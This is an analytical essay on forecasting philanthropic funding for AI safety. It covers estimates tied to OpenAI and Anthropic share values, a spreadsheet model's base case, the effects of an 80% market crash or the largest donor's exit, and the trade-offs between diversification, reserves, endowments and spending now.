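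Climate funding may not have peaked, so its history cannot show what happens after a peak. That history is also not wholly separate from the nuclear record, because MacArthur made big bets on both fields. It should still lower the estimated chance of a lasting fall in AI safety funding and raise the chance of a pause followed by growth. The size of that adjustment depends on whether AI safety gains more independent donors. The field will resemble climate philanthropy more closely if Anthropic's employees choose for themselves where to give. If most of them follow the recommendations of one or two advisers, those advisers could still remove much of the money at once by changing their minds.

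## Forecasts of AI safety funding and a worked example

Several people have estimated how much money the AI boom will bring to charity. Their yearly totals are more than fifty times what donors gave to AI safety in 2025, but they cover every cause and assume that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their value. Forecasting AI safety funding also requires estimating how much of that money will reach the field, and how much would remain if those companies lost most of their value or the largest donor left.

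### From company shares to yearly giving

The best-known estimate comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Adding the Anthropic founders' pledge and donations by Anthropic employees brought the total to about $370 billion. If the owners spend 10% of that each year, charities will receive about $37 billion a year.

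Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving rounds this to $40 billion. In a July 2026 discussion published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he called a 10% spending rate "not a crazy assumption" but warned that the figure could be far from $40 billion because it depends on the value of two volatile companies. In September, he told Semafor that "we have basically no idea" how large Coefficient itself might become.

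Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who took part in the same discussion, thought the estimate could be radically too high or too low. During earlier surges of wealth, rich people gave away only about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, giving from $370 billion would be $3.7–5.6 billion a year for all causes. That is probably too pessimistic, because more than half of the total already belongs to a charity. Berger expects the OpenAI Foundation to become a private foundation eventually, and the law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, or $11 billion on a $220 billion stake. Reich also pointed out that donors who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years have a strong reason to spend their money before then.

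Other estimates give similar totals. *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* (Fore, 2026) cites a Forbes projection of $300 billion in new philanthropic wealth and $30 billion a year in donations. *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (De Vynck and Tiku, 2026) also gives a total of about $300 billion, but includes promises by Elon Musk. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence that they are right, since they all depend heavily on the value of the same few companies.

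Forecasts for AI safety alone are much smaller. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, published in March, Hazell (2026) expected donors to direct more than $1 billion a year to the field soon, and potentially several billion. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic spending on the field up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion, and suggests it could receive that much every year if Ransohoff is right. That would require about 14% of the $37 billion to go to AI safety. Some of the new donors have other interests. According to Fore, people connected with the AI industry had given roughly $40 million in 2026 by July to improve the lives of farmed animals.

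### One run of Chuzeville's model

The most detailed attempt to get from total wealth to AI safety grants is a spreadsheet model that Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, published in July. It starts with the value of the shares and reduces it in steps, according to how much the owners can sell, how much they move into charitable funds or foundations, how much those pay out each year and what share goes to AI safety. A last step estimates how much the field could use well. The base case gives these results:

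| Source | Assets ($ billion) | Yearly money for AI safety from 2028 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 221.5 | 3.17 |
| Anthropic founders | 78.3 | 3.68 |
| Anthropic employees | 10.9 | Not counted |
| **Total** | **310.7** | **6.84** |

(Rounding explains a small difference in one total.)

The founders' assets are about a third of the OpenAI Foundation's but provide more money for AI safety, because 4.7% of them reach the field each year, compared with 1.4% of the foundation's. If the founders spent 10% of their assets a year, as Ransohoff assumes, almost half of that spending would have to go to AI safety to reach 4.7%. That is a generous assumption, since the founders have not said which causes they will support.

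In the model, yearly funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when Chuzeville assumes that large amounts of both companies' shares can be sold. It then stays almost level until 2035. The field could use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money well. The amount it can use well then grows by nearly 50% a year on average and catches up with the available money in 2033. Until then, about $20 billion would have to be saved or spent on training people and building organizations.

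Chuzeville describes the result as a scenario, not a forecast, and some of its numbers already look doubtful. Its limit of $0.92 billion for 2028 is half of what donors expect to give in 2026. Either the field can absorb money faster than Chuzeville assumed, or donors are spending much of the money on work outside the model's strict definition of AI safety.

The result also changes with the share price. At Anthropic's offer price in November, the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, which would raise their yearly contribution in the model to about $5.3 billion. At the December 4 price, the yearly contribution would be $7.7 billion. The forecast yearly contribution would have risen by more than $2 billion in under three weeks, although no founder had promised to give a larger share.

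The date of the jump is also uncertain. Marcus (2026) wrote in October, in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. A further delay could push nearly half of the money the model projects for 2028 into a later year.

### The chance of a crash

In October 2026, Austin Chen wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy, and collected comments from about five people. One question was how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter was optimistic about the companies but thought the chance was "not that low". They had asked Claude, which answered 10%, but their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested asking AI systems for a proper forecast, since they now forecast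 better than people.

One chatbot's answer and a few people's instincts are weak evidence, but past falls in share prices also suggest that the risk is substantial. Todd (2024) notes in *AI stocks could crash. And this could have implications for AI safety* that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 60% in 2022 and by more than half in 2018. Meta's shares fell by about 64% in 2022, and shares in Ted Turner's AOL Time Warner lost nearly 80% in less than two years. Falls of more than half are therefore fairly common among technology companies. Falls of 80% are rarer, but these examples can't show how much rarer, because people remember the companies that crashed.

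Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, gave several reasons to expect lower valuations, including price competition from Chinese models, legal liability for AI agents that misbehave and a court ruling against training on copyrighted material. Investors knew all of this in November and still paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares. Their judgement counts against Marcus's view, but investors have overpaid before, as they did for AOL Time Warner.

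### What an 80% fall would do to giving

Let *G* be yearly giving and *e* the share of it that depends on the value of AI companies. If those companies lose 80% of their value and the exposed giving falls in proportion, the amount left is

*G* × (1 − 0.8*e*)

The table uses the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in 2026.

| Share exposed (*e*) | Giving after the crash | Fall | Compared with 2025 |
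|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $1.41 billion | 24% | 2.5 times as much |
| 0.6 | $0.96 billion | 48% | 1.7 times as much |
| 0.9 | $0.52 billion | 72% | 8% less |

Giving would fall below its 2025 level only if donors' exposure were above about 87%. Funding has grown so fast that a severe crash might only return it to a recent level. But organizations that hired staff based on their 2026 grants would still have to lay off many of them.

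The true value of *e* depends mostly on how exposed Coefficient is. If only the OpenAI Foundation were exposed, *e* would be about 0.13. Counting Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and all of Coefficient's money as exposed too would raise it to 0.76. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have much of their wealth in AI. But Meta also earns money from advertising, so its shares might fall by 40% when AI companies fall by 80%. Treating Coefficient as half exposed for that reason gives an *e* of about 0.5 and leaves $1.12 billion after a crash, twice the 2025 total.

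The value of *G* is also uncertain. An earlier version of Manifund's directory listed an expected $350 million from Longview in 2026, and the current one lists $200 million. Total giving is only $1.38 billion if one counts only the Coefficient grants visible by November. At that total, an *e* of 0.9 would leave $0.39 billion, about a third less than in 2025.

The formula assumes that giving falls in proportion to wealth, that donors have no reserves and that no new donors arrive. Changing these assumptions can make the result much better or worse:

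- **Donors could give a larger share of what they have left.** Someone who gives away 2% of a fortune each year could keep the same grants going after an 80% fall by giving 10%. This is possible for a few years, but quickly uses up the fortune.
- **Donors could protect other causes first.** Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026, according to Semafor. Its promises to global health programmes come to $1.75 billion a year for 2027 and 2028. If a crash kept its budget at the 2026 level and it honoured those promises, only $250 million a year would remain for AI safety and everything else.
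- **Donors could draw on reserves.** With an *e* of 0.6, the crash would remove $0.89 billion a year. About $1.8 billion in safe assets, roughly one year's giving, would fill that gap for two years.
- **New donors could arrive before the crash.** If Chuzeville's $6.84 billion a year had already begun, an 80% fall would reduce it to $1.37 billion, still more than twice what the whole field received in 2025. A later crash would therefore do more damage to organizations that had grown in the meantime, but leave more money.

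With an *e* of 0.6, a 10% chance of a crash lowers expected giving only from $1.85 billion to $1.76 billion. But this average is of little use to an organization planning its payroll, because the field will either avoid the crash or lose nearly half of its donations.

### If the largest donor leaves

Moskovitz and Tuna could also stop giving to AI safety even if their fortune stayed intact. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026. With their contributions to other funds, the couple would give about $1.03 billion. Without their giving, $0.82 billion would remain.

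| | MacArthur and nuclear grants | Moskovitz and Tuna and AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donor money | 32–45% | 41–56% |
| Yearly amount | About $15 million | $0.56–1.03 billion |
| Total after the exit, if nobody replaces it | $32 million | $0.82 billion |

The lower AI figures include only the Coefficient grants visible by November. On that count, the couple's departure would remove about the same share of funding as MacArthur's did. On the higher count, AI safety would lose a larger share than any published estimate of MacArthur's share of nuclear risk funding.

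Longview's planned grants would have replaced about two-thirds of MacArthur's money. To replace the same proportion of the couple's giving, other donors would have to give almost $700 million a year, and total funding would still fall by 19%. Anthropic's founders could supply that with less than half a percent of their pledge each year, valued at the December share price, but they have not committed to doing so.

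Coefficient advises dozens of AI safety funders besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and some of those funders could give billions. If Moskovitz and Tuna withdrew, the others might keep paying Coefficient's specialists to recommend grants. The nuclear field lacked this advantage when MacArthur left, and a foundation that closes a programme usually loses the staff who ran it.

If the couple left and AI companies then lost 80% of their value, about $0.5 billion a year would remain, 10% less than in 2025. The estimate treats the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and Tallinn as fully exposed to that loss and the other remaining funders as unaffected.

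### Would a crash make the money less necessary?

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might be "fine" because safety funding would be worth much less afterwards. Companies with less money would train fewer large models, and Chen agreed that a crash probably meant recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, was much further off. If giving fell by 48% and the danger fell by at least as much, the field would be no worse funded relative to the danger.

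That depends on why the companies lost their value. If investors sold their shares because AI had stopped improving, the danger might fall by more than donations did. But cheap competing models could ruin a company's profits while AI continued to spread. Chen also imagined a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's system, which would destroy the value of Anthropic's shares without making AI any safer. It is unclear whether Chinese developers would slow down after an American crash.

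A crash could make some safety work more valuable. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) argues that weakened companies would struggle to resist restrictions and that journalists and the public would turn against them. On this view, campaigners need money most just after the crash. But a crash might also make people who had warned about powerful AI look like alarmists who had believed the industry's exaggerations. Legislators could then lose interest, much as the public lost interest in nuclear weapons after 1963.

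It would be risky to assume that the need for safety work would fall as fast as its funding. Donors would have to cut grants within months, long before anyone knew whether AI progress had slowed. If progress picked up again three years later, many of the specialists would have found other work.

### What donors could do beforehand

**Diversification** means selling some AI shares and buying other assets. Reducing *e* from 0.6 to 0.3 would preserve an extra $0.44 billion a year after an 80% fall. Donors would give up some gains if AI shares kept rising, though American donors can avoid capital gains tax by giving shares to a charity, which can then sell them. According to the Associated Press, many Anthropic employees cannot yet sell or give away most of their shares, so they have to accept the risk for now. Having many donors, as the Astralis Foundation does, also offers protection, but those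 donors could still lose money at the same time in a wider stock market fall.

Donors or the organizations they support can hold reserves. Reich objects to donor-advised funds partly because the companies that manage them earn fees while the money stays invested. Berger replied that donors withdraw about 20% a year on average. Reich answered that many accounts could pay out nothing despite that average. For a donor worried about a crash, a donor-advised fund is useful only if the donor sells the AI shares in it and plans when to spend the proceeds.

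**Endowments** provide income indefinitely but need a lot of capital. If an endowment can safely pay out 4% a year, a small institute with a $2 million budget would need $50 million. Sustaining the field's expected 2026 budget would take about $46 billion, more than a quarter of the Anthropic founders' pledge at the December price.

**Multi-year grants** let organizations plan further ahead, despite short-term changes in share prices. They offer the most protection when the donor pays the full amount at the start. A promise of three annual payments is only as reliable as the donor's finances, as FTX's grantees discovered. But paying early makes it harder for a donor to stop funding poor work.

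### The case against saving

If the greatest danger is only a few years away, money saved for 2030 may arrive too late. Suppose that safe investments earn 2% a year after inflation and that each year there is a 20% chance that the period in which safety work can help comes to an end. A dollar saved for two years is then worth

1.02² × 0.8² = 0.67

of a dollar spent today. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a crash during those two years. Saving would be the better choice only if a dollar did about six times as much good after a crash as it does now. If the yearly chance of running out of time were 5% instead of 20%, 1.7 times as much would be enough.

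As a simple estimate of the extra value, if halving a field's funding doubles the value of the next dollar, a crash with an *e* of 0.6 would make each dollar worth 1.9 times as much, and one with an *e* of 0.9 would make it worth 3.6 times as much. A reserve would be worthwhile if the danger were distant, but not if donors had a one-in-five chance each year of running out of time. The calculation leaves out the harm from losing experienced teams, which would strengthen the case for a reserve.

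Early safety work may also be more useful because later researchers can build on it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making AI more capable. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the original danger was lower. These results depend on Gan's assumptions and concern computing power, not donations, but donors also pay for knowledge that reduces danger in every later year.

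Donors who wait could buy far more safety research with the same money if AI systems become able to do it cheaply. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses using donations to buy AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Donors would need to have cash ready at the right moment, and the research would have to produce results before more dangerous systems arrived.

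The choice is easier for money that the field cannot use yet, because saving it does little harm. In Chuzeville's base case, there would be about $20 billion of such money by 2032. A donor who expects the danger soon can sell AI shares now and spend the proceeds on grants this year, which protects the money from a crash without delaying the work.
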